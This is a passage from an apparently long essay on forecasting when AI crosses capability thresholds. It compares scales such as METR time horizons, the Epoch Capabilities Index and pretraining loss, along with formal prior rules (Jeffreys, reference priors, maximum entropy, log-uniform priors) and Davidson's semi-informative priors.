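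This is the ECI formula with log h as the capability and log t as the difficulty. METR can measure t with a clock, whereas Epoch AI has to infer D from the scores. But timing tasks does not show whether hours or log hours measure capability better. The formula can also be written without logarithms as 1/(1 + (t/h)^α), which fits the results equally well.

The timings also depend on who does the tasks. METR's own engineers were about ten times as fast as its hired programmers on tasks taken from METR's code. If slower people had done all the tasks, every horizon would be longer by roughly the same factor, which would shift a prior along the logarithmic scale without changing its shape. METR also warns that a time horizon does not measure how long an AI can work independently.

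The logarithm of a model's horizon closely tracks its raw score, the plain share of METR's tasks that it completes. This is because the tasks are spread fairly evenly over the logarithm of their length, so each doubling of the horizon adds a similar number of completed tasks, or roughly six percentage points of raw score. The same successes and failures therefore produce a raw score that rises roughly in a straight line over time and a horizon that grows exponentially.

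### The case that capability has no good y-axis

More generally, one can argue that AI capability has no scale on which equal intervals are equal improvements. Measuring capability from test results takes two inferences. The first is from the results to whatever the test measures, such as a general tendency to answer benchmark questions correctly, and it relies on assumptions such as the choice of link function. The second is from that quantity to the capability people care about, and usually we know only that the two tend to increase together. So we can use these measures to tell that one model is better than another, but not by how much.

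Hours are not a natural scale for capability, even though they have a true zero and real multiples. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of 293 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.6 had one of 719 minutes. If capability were proportional to time horizon, the 426-minute gain between them would exceed all the progress in AI up to Opus 4.5. The same problem arises with any quantity that doubles steadily, because the latest doubling always adds as much as everything before it. A prior spread evenly over hours also treats equal differences in hours as equal distances, which is why it put just over half its probability in the final doubling of the simplified case.

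The exponential growth in models' time horizons may partly reflect how the time people need rises with a task's difficulty. A task that is somewhat harder for a person tends to take several times as long, and research on human test-taking finds that differences in ability multiply or divide completion times. If so, steady gains in a model's ability would appear as exponential growth in its time horizon.

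One reply is to take logarithms. Opus 4.6 is then 1.3 doublings ahead of Opus 4.5, while Opus 4.5 is more than six doublings ahead of GPT-4, which had a horizon of about four minutes. This removes the absurd comparison, but a straight line on a logarithmic graph doesn't show that capability is proportional to the logarithm of the horizon. Another reply is that different measures agree. The ECI and METR's horizons have a correlation of 0.85, which suggests that both reflect some real common factor. The correlation is good evidence about the order of the models but much weaker evidence about the distances between them.

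A third reply is that the shape of the curve seldom matters, since nearly every measure is improving quickly. That may be enough for someone deciding whether to take AI progress seriously, but setting a prior over a threshold also requires knowing how far apart levels of capability are. Others compare the problem to early temperature measurement, where different thermometer liquids gave different scales and physicists eventually found a principled one. AI research has no such theory yet. Even if it did, equal steps on the scale might not have equal effects, just as a change of one degree matters far more at the boiling point of water than just below it.

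The argument is convincing against anyone who spreads belief evenly over "capability" and treats the result as neutral. It is weaker against a forecaster with a particular threshold in mind. That forecaster needs a scale on which there is some reason to think equal intervals are equally likely to contain the threshold, and it doesn't have to be the true scale of capability.

### Exponential or S-shaped growth

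The choice of scale also affects what the record of past progress seems to show. METR fits a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon over time, so its fitted horizon grows exponentially. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's horizons for 15 leading models and found that growth had begun to slow on 6 June 2025. Their curve had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

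Ge and colleagues measured the curves' errors in the horizon itself, whereas METR had minimised errors in its logarithm. Suppose a curve gives GPT-4 a horizon of eight minutes when the true figure is four. That four-minute error counts for little next to a 10% error on a three-hour horizon, which is 18 minutes. On the logarithmic scale, the GPT-4 error is much larger. A fit in minutes therefore depends mostly on the newest models and very little on the early ones. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair and that their aim was to show that slowing growth was plausible.

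A later measurement soon cast doubt on their simple curve, which can never rise above twice its height at the turning point. GPT-5 came out two months after the turning point with a horizon of about three hours, so the curve's ceiling could be no higher than about six hours. METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, although the margin of error extended down to five hours.

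A second model from the same paper is harder to dismiss. It multiplies two S-shaped curves, one for basic language models and one for the reasoning methods that developers added in 2024. Ge and colleagues prove that a series of such curves, each starting as the previous one levels off, can look like continuing exponential growth until the final one flattens. On this view, the trend continues only as long as new breakthroughs arrive, and we can't tell from the record whether they will.

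*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* reaches a similar conclusion about the data with a different statistical model. Four shapes of growth, one of which levels off, fit the data equally well but give different forecasts. The 95% interval for when AI reaches a horizon of 125 years runs from June 2031 to October 2033 if the logarithm of the horizon grows linearly, and from July 2028 to March 2032 if it follows a quadratic curve. This uncertainty about when AI reaches a given horizon adds to any uncertainty about which horizon is the threshold.

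### How compute and loss can mislead

Training compute seems a good scale because developers choose it directly and more of it tends to produce better models, but outsiders often do not know how much a model used. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that public estimates for Claude models had typically been too high. Most Claude models released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and many took far fewer, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on Kaplan's post. A forecaster who relied on inflated estimates would place known models too high on the scale, and would then set any threshold judged against them too high as well.

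Effective compute corrects for better algorithms, but the correction is an estimate, and its error compounds each year. If the yearly gain in efficiency is uncertain by a factor of two, effective compute is uncertain by a factor of eight after three years.

A threshold stated in loss does not require counting operations. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki proposes loss as a shared measure for safety limits and publishes figures for loss on the company's internal code. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began producing major results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at 0.68 to 0.70 but does not know what they will be.

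Kaplan replied that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful work, can greatly improve a model without changing its pretraining loss. The comparison below, from IT之家, uses Anthropic's own version of the ECI.

| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

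GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores well below it on the index. The two measures rank the models in opposite orders, so no change of scale can convert one into the other. A safety limit set at a loss of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3.

Loss also gives an odd picture of the pace of progress. As thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss despite coming out almost three years apart. Between those two models, the time horizon went from about four minutes to about six hours. Loss then began to fall steeply in 2026, which OpenAI attributes mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power. Someone watching loss alone would have missed most of the progress up to 2025 and might then have thought that progress suddenly began in 2026. Part of the drop could also come from how loss was measured.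 Thezvi reports concerns about a change in how the models split text into pieces, and notes that OpenAI used only a small amount of test text.

OpenAI also acknowledges that loss has a floor above zero, because no model can predict text perfectly, and that nobody knows where the floor is. Near the floor, small falls in loss may bring large gains in ability. Researchers often find that the part of the loss above the floor shrinks as a power of compute, which makes the logarithm of that part a natural scale. If the floor is 0.50, the step from 0.76 to 0.69 is about 70% as large on this scale as the step from 0.91 to 0.76. If the floor is 0.65, it is almost 20% larger. A flat prior on this scale gives each step probability in proportion to its size, so those probabilities depend on where the floor is.

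### Practical grounds for choosing

Forecasters often prefer a scale on which past progress has been steady, because a prior spread evenly over that scale is also spread evenly over dates. But anyone can make such a scale by labelling each capability level with the date AI reached it. Steadiness is informative only if progress that looked steady on a scale in early data stays steady in later data. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared several curves by how well they predicted held-out data, and found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures. According to Epoch AI, growth on the ECI sped up by 90% in April 2024, and growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40% that October.

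Both the earlier steadiness and the later acceleration may come partly from the tests. Authors design benchmarks to separate current models from those they expect soon, so the tests change along with the models. If AI progress slowed while each new benchmark covered a narrower range of ability, scores on each one would still climb quickly. The index could then keep rising in a straight line unless the statistical model corrected for the narrower range, which it can do only by relying on the link function. Benchmarks released since 2024 do have steeper slopes, about 1.5 times as steep on average, and many of them test the multi-step reasoning at which newer models are strong. METR's suite has a similar boundary between very short software actions and longer tasks, and the acceleration in its scores begins near that boundary. But models that really improved faster could produce the same pattern,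 so the acceleration may still be real.

Another reason to choose a scale is that it is causally linked to the capability. An AI that replaces programmers has to finish long projects, so task length is more directly relevant to the threshold than the ability to predict text. But task length as METR measures it may be only loosely related to the ability to do real work. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's tasks are self-contained and easy to check, whereas real work often involves other people and goals that change along the way. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from OpenAI's internal data that the 80% horizon on real research tasks grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's graph implied. If the gap persists, a task length that seems right as a threshold for real work will be too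 low on METR's scale.

The causal link may also weaken as tasks get longer. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that many people expect horizons to grow faster than exponentially, because an AI that can plan and correct its errors over several weeks should also manage several months. A prior spread evenly over the logarithm of hours would then place two nearly identical levels of ability far apart. The AI Futures Project later moved its forecasts to coding uplift, which is closer to the economic effect but harder to measure.

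A useful scale should also remain measurable near the threshold. Lee explains that METR's interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, leaving little evidence of where its ability ended. The 80% horizons may also be about ten times too long, according to *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, because METR's statistical model does not account for differences in difficulty among tasks of the same length. A forecaster who corrected the AI models' horizons for this would have to check whether the threshold needed the same correction.

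*Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) proposes a scale that would not run out of hard tasks. In the test, a model has to find the pattern behind a sequence and continue it. The difficulty of an item is the information needed to describe the pattern, in bits, plus the logarithm of the number of steps needed to carry out the description. Each additional bit doubles the size of the search for an answer. Because the items start from a known pattern, a fairly weak model can help to produce and check items that no current model can solve. The scale has a true zero, and across twelve models, the abilities measured on it had a correlation of 0.76 with the ECI. But the number of bits depends on which language model describes the pattern, and continuing sequences is very different from most jobs.

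A forecaster may also choose the wrong scale because it is easy to measure. Loss is easy to measure at any level but is only weakly linked to particular capabilities. Developers may also train for whatever measure regulators or forecasters adopt, a danger Kaplan raised about loss.

A scale is also more useful if we are fairly certain which value on it counts as crossing the threshold. To compare scales in this respect, we need to express the uncertainty in a common unit, such as calendar time. Eli Lifland's 80% interval for the time horizon of a superhuman coder runs from one month to 1,200 years, which is almost 14 doublings. At one doubling every 4.5 months, the threshold alone adds about five years of uncertainty. If a threshold on another scale added only two years, that would be a reason to prefer that scale.

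A forecaster can remove uncertainty about the threshold by using the capability itself as the scale. If the scale is the share of programming work that AI does without help, full automation is at exactly 100%. This moves the uncertainty from the threshold to the forecast of when AI will reach it. The relevant uncertainty is the combined uncertainty about the threshold and the best available score.

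These grounds often conflict, and none determines a single scale, but they can rule some out. For the company and its programmers, task length is plausibly linked to the job, and progress has been much steadier in the logarithm of task length than in hours. A prior spread evenly over the logarithm therefore has more support than one spread evenly over hours.

### Whether one scale is enough

A single scale works best if AI systems improve at everything together. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, examined the scores of AI models on twelve benchmarks, four of them based on professional work or multi-step tool use. Among the 96 model versions with a full set of scores, one general factor accounted for 74.5% of the variation the benchmarks shared. The four work-related benchmarks did not form a separate factor under the rule Zhu set in advance.

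Zhu got a different answer from a prediction test, which hid one work-related benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. The simple average of those eleven explained 77% of the variation, and a three-factor summary explained 81%. This gain was small but statistically clear with the linear methods that predicted best, though it reversed with decision-tree methods. A single index therefore captures most of the differences between models, but probably not all of them.

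Some of that general factor may not reflect a shared ability. Zhu found that a model's release date accounted for about half of the variation in the factor. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) found that the general factor in an earlier set of models was largely a proxy for their size. Skills that improved together because developers worked on all of them at once could stop improving together if developers changed their priorities.

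The choice of benchmarks matters too. Recent progress looks somewhat different on Anthropic's version of the capability index than on Epoch AI's. Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's contains more coding and independent computer work, while mathematics accounts for more of the progress at the top of Epoch AI's. A threshold for automating programmers could therefore look closer on one index than on the other, even if both calculations are correct.

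When a capability needs several distinct skills, a forecaster can set a threshold for each. Lifland and Jurkovic did something similar when they added time for abilities that their benchmark did not cover. The combined forecast depends on how closely the skills are linked. Suppose a job needs two skills, and AI has a 50% chance of reaching each threshold by a certain date. The chance of reaching both is 25% if the two are independent. It is about 38% if the margins by which AI passes or misses the thresholds follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.75, and 50% if the correlation is perfect. A strong general factor is a reason to expect models' scores to rise together, but not to expect the two thresholds to be equally high. A forecaster who relies on one index may therefore still overestimate the chance that AI will be able to do the whole job.

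## Default priors derived from formal rules

Statisticians have long tried to derive priors from formal rules, so that everyone who describes a problem the same way gets the same prior. The rules start from the structure of the problem, such as its symmetries or how the data arise. If one of them worked for capability thresholds, forecasters would not have to argue over whether to spread belief evenly over hours, the logarithm of hours, or tasks per hour.

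Harold Jeffreys, who devised the best-known rule, at first believed that a claim has exactly one correct probability given any body of evidence. Kass and Wasserman (1996), in *The Selection of Prior Distributions by Formal Rules*, describe how he later came to see default priors as conventions that scientists could set by international agreement, like units of measurement. Most of the field had come to share this view by the time of their review.

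### Symmetries of the problem

In *The Well-Posed Problem* (1973), the physicist E. T. Jaynes applies the principle of indifference to problems rather than events, because he thought applying it to events was a mistake. If a person has the same state of knowledge in two problems, they must assign the same probabilities in both. The answer to a problem therefore cannot depend on details that its statement omits, which limits the possible answers. This is the method of transformation groups. A transformation is a change, such as a rotation, that turns a problem into an equivalent one.

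Jaynes used the method on Bertrand's question of how often a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of the inscribed equilateral triangle. He pictured someone tossing long straws onto a circle on the floor. The question does not specify which way the observer faces or the circle's size or exact position, so changing any of these must not change the answer.

Let r be the distance from the centre of the circle to the midpoint of the chord. Rotational symmetry means the density of midpoints can depend only on r. Comparing the circle with a smaller one inside it then leaves only densities proportional to r^(q−2), with q positive, and the chance of a long chord is (1/2)^q. This excludes an even spread over the chord's angle, but it allows an even spread over its distance from the centre (q = 1) or over the position of its midpoint (q = 2). A straw can also cross two slightly displaced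 circles at once, and the probabilities for both match only if q = 1, so the answer is 1/2. Jaynes and a colleague tossed broom straws onto a five-inch circle, and the chord lengths from 128 successful tosses closely fitted the prediction.

Drory (2015), in *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups*, shows that the last step depends on picking the chord by throwing straws. What it means to move the circle depends on how the chord is picked, and with other ways of picking it the same three symmetries lead to 1/3 or 1/4. The experiment therefore confirms a prediction about carelessly thrown straws but does not show that Bertrand's question was about straws. Jaynes doubted that his method could solve the wine and water puzzle. He suggested that the puzzle leaves so much unspecified that perhaps no distribution can respect all the symmetries.

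### Jeffreys's rule and benchmark scores

The rule that Jeffreys published in 1946 depends on how the data would vary with the unknown quantity. For an unknown θ, the Fisher information is

I(θ) = E[(d log p(data | θ) / dθ)²]

where E is the average over the data that θ would produce. The information is high where a small change in θ would noticeably change the data, so that an experiment could tell neighbouring values apart. Jeffreys's rule makes the prior density proportional to √I(θ).

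The resulting prior does not depend on the scale. Let ψ be the same unknown on another scale, such as the logarithm of θ. By the chain rule, the derivative with respect to θ is the derivative with respect to ψ times dψ/dθ. Squaring and averaging gives

I(θ) = I(ψ) (dψ/dθ)², and so √I(θ) = √I(ψ) |dψ/dθ|

If a prior from Jeffreys's rule is moved to another scale with the usual formula for densities, the result is the prior the rule gives on that scale. Two forecasters who apply the rule on different scales therefore end up with the same beliefs, which flat priors don't guarantee. Kass and Wasserman point out that other rules also have this property, so the property alone doesn't single out Jeffreys's.

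Let p be the chance that a model solves a benchmark problem. The derivative of the log-likelihood is 1/p after a success and −1/(1 − p) after a failure. The information from one problem is the expected square of this derivative, which is 1/p + 1/(1 − p), or 1/(p(1 − p)). The Jeffreys prior is proportional to the square root of the information, 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is highest near 0% and 100%. A percentage point counts for more near either end because it makes a larger relative difference to the expected number of successes or failures. For example, going from 1% to 2% doubles the expected number of successes, while going from 50% to 51% hardly changes it.

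The table compares this prior with one flat in the score and one flat in the score's log-odds (the Haldane prior). The first column of figures assumes that the score lies between 1% and 99%. The other two columns allow any score from 0 to 100% and show what each prior implies after a model fails 20 out of 20 problems.

| Prior | Chance that the score is below 90% | Estimated success rate after 20 failures | Chance that the true rate is above 5% after 20 failures |
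|---|---|---|---|
| Flat in score | 91% | 4.5% | 34% |
| Jeffreys | 84% | 2.4% | 15% |
| Flat in log-odds (Haldane) | 74% | 0 | 0 |

The flat, Jeffreys and Haldane priors are all Beta priors, with densities proportional to p^(a−1) (1 − p)^(b−1). The parameters a and b act like counts of successes and failures already seen, so after s successes in n problems the estimate of p is (a + s)/(a + b + n). Both parameters are 1 for the flat prior, 1/2 for the Jeffreys prior and 0 for the Haldane prior. The flat prior gives Laplace's rule of succession. After 20 failures and no successes, the three estimates are 1/22, 0.5/21 and 0/20.

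The Haldane estimate of zero is not sensible, because it treats 20 failures as proof that the model can never succeed. The Haldane prior has an infinite total and yields a proper distribution only after at least one success and one failure. After failures alone, all the probability concentrates towards zero. The gap between the other two priors matters more in practice. After 20 failures, the probability that the success rate exceeds 5% is 34% under the flat prior and 15% under the Jeffreys prior. An evaluator who must rule out a success rate above 5% on a dangerous task would need many more than 20 problems under either prior, and more under the flat prior.

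The choice of prior matters much less with a moderate number of results. *Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation* (Ergun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) predicts how AI systems would do on a benchmark from at most 31 of their results. Its Beta prior has the weight of two observations, and the prior's mean comes from about 17.7 million public responses. After 31 results, moving that mean from 10% to 90% would change the prediction by less than five percentage points. On 79 pairs of systems and benchmarks, a mean of 50%, which makes this prior flat, did very slightly better than the fitted mean.

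Kass and Wasserman similarly consider Jeffreys's rule and its variants reasonable with large samples, but think it dangerous to trust any default when samples are small. In *The Case for Objective Bayesian Analysis*, Berger (2004) is more favourable, and urges statisticians to accept formal default methods with confidence but be wary of casual ones.

Under Jeffreys's rule, the prior depends on the plan of the experiment. Suppose a model fails 20 problems and solves the 21st. If the evaluator had planned to run exactly 21 problems, the rule leads to an estimated success rate of 6.8%. If the plan was to stop at the first success, the prior is proportional to 1/(p√(1 − p)) and the estimate is 4.7%. Most Bayesians would say that the conclusions should be the same because the results are. Cousins (2018), in *Lectures on Statistics in Theory*, explains that the rule derives the prior from the measurement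 procedure, not from any thought about the quantity itself.

### Jeffreys's rule and a threshold

The dependence on the experiment is much more serious for a threshold. The following derivation is original and does not come from the statistical literature. Let x be a model's level on some scale and T the threshold on the same scale. Suppose the chance p that the model succeeds in a trial of the capability is σ(a(x − T)), the S-shaped curve that Epoch AI uses for benchmarks, with a as its steepness. The derivative of p with respect to T is −ap(1 − p). Squaring this and dividing by p(1 − p) gives the information from one trial, and independent trials add up:

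I(T) = Σ a²p(1 − p)

Each term is largest when T equals x, where p is 50%, and shrinks towards zero as T moves away from x in either direction. Jeffreys's rule therefore puts most belief near the levels people happen to test.

In the example of the company and its programmers, x and the threshold T are natural logarithms of hours, and a is 2. The threshold again lies between 100 and 10,000 hours, and the company runs its trials with an AI whose horizon is h hours. The prior probability that the threshold is at most t hours is then proportional to arctan(t/h) − arctan(100/h).

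| Horizon of the AI in the trials | Prior chance that T is at most 1,000 hours |
|---|---|
| 100 hours | 88% |
| 1,000 hours | 50% |
| 10,000 hours | 12% |

These are beliefs held before any trial. Running more trials at the same horizon would not change them, since that multiplies the information by the same factor everywhere. If the company ran trials at every doubling of the horizon, the prior would be close to log-uniform, but only because the trials were evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale.

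Companies can only test models that exist, so their tests cluster at or below the current frontier. A prior based on those tests would make the threshold look close for that reason alone. This weakens one possible defense of the rule, that evaluators run tests where they expect the threshold to be, so the test plan carries information. Kass and Wasserman mention this argument for experiments in general. It would have some force here if evaluators could test at any level.

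If the threshold is sharp, Jeffreys's rule gives no prior. In the earlier version of the example, an AI below T always failed its trial and an AI at or above T succeeded four times in five. The likelihood is then one constant for T up to x and another for T above x. Its slope is zero on both sides and does not exist at the jump, so there is no Fisher information from which to build a density. As the curve σ becomes steeper, the prior concentrates around the tested levels.

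### Reference priors

In 1979 the statistician José Bernardo proposed choosing the prior that the data can be expected to change most. He measured the change from prior to posterior by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, and calculated it as if the experiment were repeated indefinitely. In *Reference Analysis*, Bernardo presents the resulting "reference prior" as a standard for scientific communication, not as anyone's actual belief.

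Bernardo's reference prior is the same as the Jeffreys prior when there is one unknown and the likelihood is smooth. It is more useful when there are several unknowns. Suppose an evaluator measures an AI twice on each of many tasks to estimate how much its results vary between runs. Each task has its own unknown average, and the errors are normally distributed. If the evaluator applies Jeffreys's rule to all the unknowns together, the estimated variance settles at half its true value, and adding more tasks does not correct it. The reference prior gives the right answer once the evaluator names the variance as the quantity of interest. Jeffreys knew of such problems and advised treating averages separately from the other unknowns.

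*The Formal Definition of Reference Priors* (Berger, Bernardo and Sun, 2009) gave the method a rigorous general definition that requires only very weak conditions. Another original calculation shows that the method gives an answer for a sharp threshold, where Jeffreys's rule fails, but not a useful one. Suppose the company will run trials with a 1,000-hour AI until it is certain whether that AI is good enough. The trials can only show whether T is above 1,000 hours, and the expected information from them is greatest if both answers are equally likely. The reference prior therefore gives 50% to each side but doesn't determine how to spread belief within each side.

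If the company also plans trials at 3,000 hours, there are three possible findings, and the probability that T is at most 1,000 hours falls to one third. This is partition dependence again, with the testing schedule now dividing up the possibilities.

### Maximum entropy

Jaynes also promoted a way to combine ignorance with partial knowledge. The entropy of a list of probabilities, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, is larger the more evenly they are spread. *Prior Probabilities* (Jaynes, 1968) recommends the distribution with the highest entropy among those that fit what is known, such as an average. He argues that this distribution can come about in more ways than any other. If only the list of cases is known, the method gives each case equal probability, so the result depends on which cases are listed.

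On a continuous scale, the entropy has to be measured relative to a base measure m, which specifies what counts as evenly spread:

H = −∫ p(x) log(p(x)/m(x)) dx

If the forecaster knows nothing else, the entropy H is highest when the prior p is proportional to the base measure m. The method therefore returns the forecaster's base measure as the prior, which Kass and Wasserman call "rather circular".

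Partial knowledge makes the base measure matter less. Suppose the company's forecaster learns that the average of T is 2,000 hours. The chance that T is at most 1,000 hours is then 37% if the base measure is flat in hours, 52% if it is flat in the logarithm of hours and 67% if it is flat in tasks per hour, compared with 9%, 50% and 91% without the average. But it is hard to see how anyone could know the average of an uncertain threshold without already having a prior from which to calculate it.

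Maximum entropy can also conflict with Bayes' rule. Kass and Wasserman give the example of a die whose average roll is known to be 3.5. Maximum entropy gives each face a probability of one sixth. If someone then reports that a roll was odd, Bayes' rule gives one third each to 1, 3 and 5. If "odd" is instead added as a second constraint, maximising entropy again gives about 22%, 32% and 47%. A forecaster who used the method would have to decide whether to treat each new finding about AI as evidence or as a constraint.

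### The log-uniform prior and its end points

Jaynes suggested using transformation groups to find the base measure. For a length of time, the obvious transformation is a change of unit. Suppose one forecaster states T in hours and another in minutes, and neither has any idea how large it is. They are in the same state of knowledge, so by Jaynes's principle they must use the same function f for their densities. If changing the unit multiplies every number by c, the belief in a small slice has to stay the same:

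f(t) dt = f(ct) c dt, and so f(ct) = f(t)/c

Setting t to 1 gives f(c) = f(1)/c for every c, so the density must be proportional to 1/t. The prior mass between two values then depends only on their ratio, so this is the log-uniform prior. Jeffreys also favoured 1/t for positive quantities because it keeps its form when the quantity is raised to any power, such as the reciprocal, which converts hours per task into tasks per hour.

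Invariance under a change of unit is the best available formal argument for any prior over a time horizon, and it gives a prior that is flat in the logarithm of the horizon. The argument does not carry over to every measure. The Epoch Capabilities Index has an arbitrary zero, so the corresponding requirement is invariance under a shift of the zero, which gives a prior that is flat in index points. The two priors agree only if the index is linear in the logarithm of the horizon.

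The log-uniform prior does not give probabilities until someone chooses end points. It assigns equal belief to every tenfold range, such as 1–10 hours or 10–100 hours, and there are infinitely many of these ranges in both directions, so the total is infinite.

In the table, the lower end stays at 100 hours and the upper end varies. As before, the best available horizon starts at 100 hours and doubles every four months.

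| Upper end | Chance that T is at most 1,000 hours | Median of T | Time until the frontier reaches the median | Chance of crossing in each doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 hours | 50% | 1,000 hours | 13 months | 15% |
| 100,000 hours | 33% | 3,200 hours | 20 months | 10% |
| 1,000,000 hours | 25% | 10,000 hours | 27 months | 7.5% |

A million hours is 500 working years, which is less than the 1,200 years at the top of Lifland's 80% interval for a superhuman coder. Moving the upper end from 10,000 to 1,000,000 hours halves the chance that T is at most 1,000 hours and delays the median by more than a year, even though we have learned nothing new about AI or the job. As the upper end rises without limit, the chance that T lies below any fixed value falls towards zero.

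Statisticians often use priors with an infinite total, because the data can still produce a proper posterior. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) stresses that one must check that the posterior is proper. It is not proper if no AI has crossed the threshold, because each failure rules out some low values but leaves an infinite total above them. The forecaster would therefore need to set an upper limit on the threshold until some AI succeeded.

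Setting the end points very far apart does not help either. Kass and Wasserman warn that when data are scarce, the answers from a very wide but proper prior depend heavily on the chosen width. In 1983 the information theorist Jorma Rissanen derived a prior for whole numbers that needs no end points, because it falls slightly faster than 1/n, just fast enough for its total to be finite. But it makes the forecast depend on the unit, since it gives 52% of the probability to the numbers 1 and 2. A forecaster would think that T is probably two hours or less if they counted in hours, but two years or less if they counted in years.

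End points also weaken the argument for the log-uniform prior. Someone who knows that T lies between 100 and 10,000 hours is not in the same state of knowledge as someone who knows that it lies between 100 and 10,000 minutes, so Jaynes's principle no longer requires them to use the same function. Spreading belief evenly over the logarithm within the range is then a further assumption. A lognormal curve like Lifland's has no hard end points, but the forecaster still has to choose its centre and width, which none of these rules determines.

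## Priors learned from earlier technologies and capabilities

Earlier cases can help a forecaster choose the centre and width of a prior. The forecaster can look at how long people have tried and failed to build something, how long comparable technologies took to develop, or how far earlier AI capabilities had to improve before they became reliable.

### Laplace's rule and the choice of trial

Laplace's rule of succession can be used to forecast from a run of failures as well as a run of successes. After n failures and no successes, the next trial has a 1/(n + 2) chance of succeeding, and the chance of at least one success in the next m trials is m/(n + m + 1).

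Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, applied the rule to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. AI became a research field in 1956, at a workshop at Dartmouth College. If each year after that is a trial, 64 had failed by the end of 2020. The rule then gives a 1/66 chance of AGI in 2021 and a 16/81 chance, or about 20%, by the end of 2036.

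Treating each year as one trial is arbitrary, and the choice matters a great deal in a field's early years. The rule gives the first trial a 50% chance of success however short it is, so the chance that researchers would build AGI in the first year of the field was 50% with yearly trials, 92% with monthly trials and over 99% with daily trials. After decades of failure these differences nearly disappear. The chance of AGI between 2021 and 2036 is 19.8% with yearly trials and 20.0% with daily ones, because shortening the trials multiplies the numbers of past and future trials by the same factor.

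Changing what counts as a trial has a lasting effect on the forecast. When Davidson changed only the definition of a trial and kept the rest of Laplace's rule, the estimated chance of AGI by 2036 ranged from 14% to 71%. The highest figure came from counting each year of one researcher's work as a trial, because a growing field has many more of these in later years.

This is the problem of scale again. Suppose the best AI has a horizon of 100 hours and cannot replace the company's programmers. If each hour of horizon is a trial, 100 trials have failed, and the chance that the threshold is at most 1,000 hours is 900/1,001, or about 90%. Spreading belief evenly over tasks per hour gives almost the same result. If each doubling of the horizon is a trial and the count starts at six minutes, about ten trials have failed and another 3.3 would reach 1,000 hours, so the chance is 23%. Starting the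 count at six seconds lowers it to 16%.

### Davidson's four inputs

Davidson thought 20% was too high because ambitious research projects almost never succeed in their first year. He replaced Laplace's rule with a family of rules in which the chance of success on the next trial, after n failures, is

1/(N + n/v)

The first-trial probability is 1/N. The number of virtual successes, v, works like a count of successes from before the trials began, and a higher v makes the forecast change more slowly. The other two inputs, the start time and the definition of a trial, together determine n. Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2 and v is 1.

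If the first-trial probability is 1/100, then after 50 failures the chance on the next trial is 1/600 if v is 0.1, 1/150 if v is 1, and 1/105 if v is 10. Davidson found the drop to 1/600 much too large and the drop to 1/105 much too small, and preferred v between 0.5 and 1.

When v is 1, the chance of success within the first n trials is n/(N − 1 + n), so the median is N − 1 trials. If the first-trial probability is 1/300 per year, there is an even chance of success within 299 years, and the 80% interval runs from 33 to about 2,700 years. The distribution is a symmetrical bell curve on a logarithmic scale, much like Lifland's for the superhuman coder.

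Davidson set the first-trial probability by looking at reference classes, which are groups of past cases that resemble the one in question.

| Reference class | Yearly first-trial probability | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Above 1/3,000; cautious estimate 1/300, optimistic estimate 1/50 | Eleven successes with a median time of 75 years, adjusted for forgotten failures |
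| High-impact technologies that researchers were pursuing in 2020 | Below 1/100 | Ten such projects, with fewer than 0.5 expected to succeed in ten years |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Two such events in history |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | The rate at which mathematicians resolved them |

The best data came from the conjectures, but he considered them the least relevant to AGI. He thought the ambitious technologies were the most relevant, although that list includes only successes. His preferred range was 1/1,000 to 1/100, with a central estimate of 1/300.

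Choosing a reference class is much like choosing how to divide up the possibilities under the principle of indifference, because AGI belongs to many classes with different success rates. One reviewer suggested using ancient ambitions such as immortality and turning lead into gold, which would have given a much lower probability. But past cases add evidence that an even spread of probability lacks. For example, if the median success in a class took 75 years, a 50% chance in the first year is very hard to defend.

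The start time matters much less when earlier years are given less weight. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, moving the start from 1956 to 5000 BC cuts the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4.2% to 0.2% if every year counts equally. But far less technological progress happened in a Bronze Age year than in a recent one. When Davidson weighted years by economic growth, population or technological progress, all the years before 1956 counted for between 139 and 220 modern years, and the chance by 2036 was about 3%.

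### Years, researchers or computing power

With yearly trials and his central inputs, Davidson put the chance of AGI by 2036 at 4%. He also tried counting each 1% increase in the total amount of AI research ever done as a trial. He took this definition from an economic model in which the rate of progress depends on the number of researchers L and the level of technology A:

dA/dt = δLA^φ, with φ below 1

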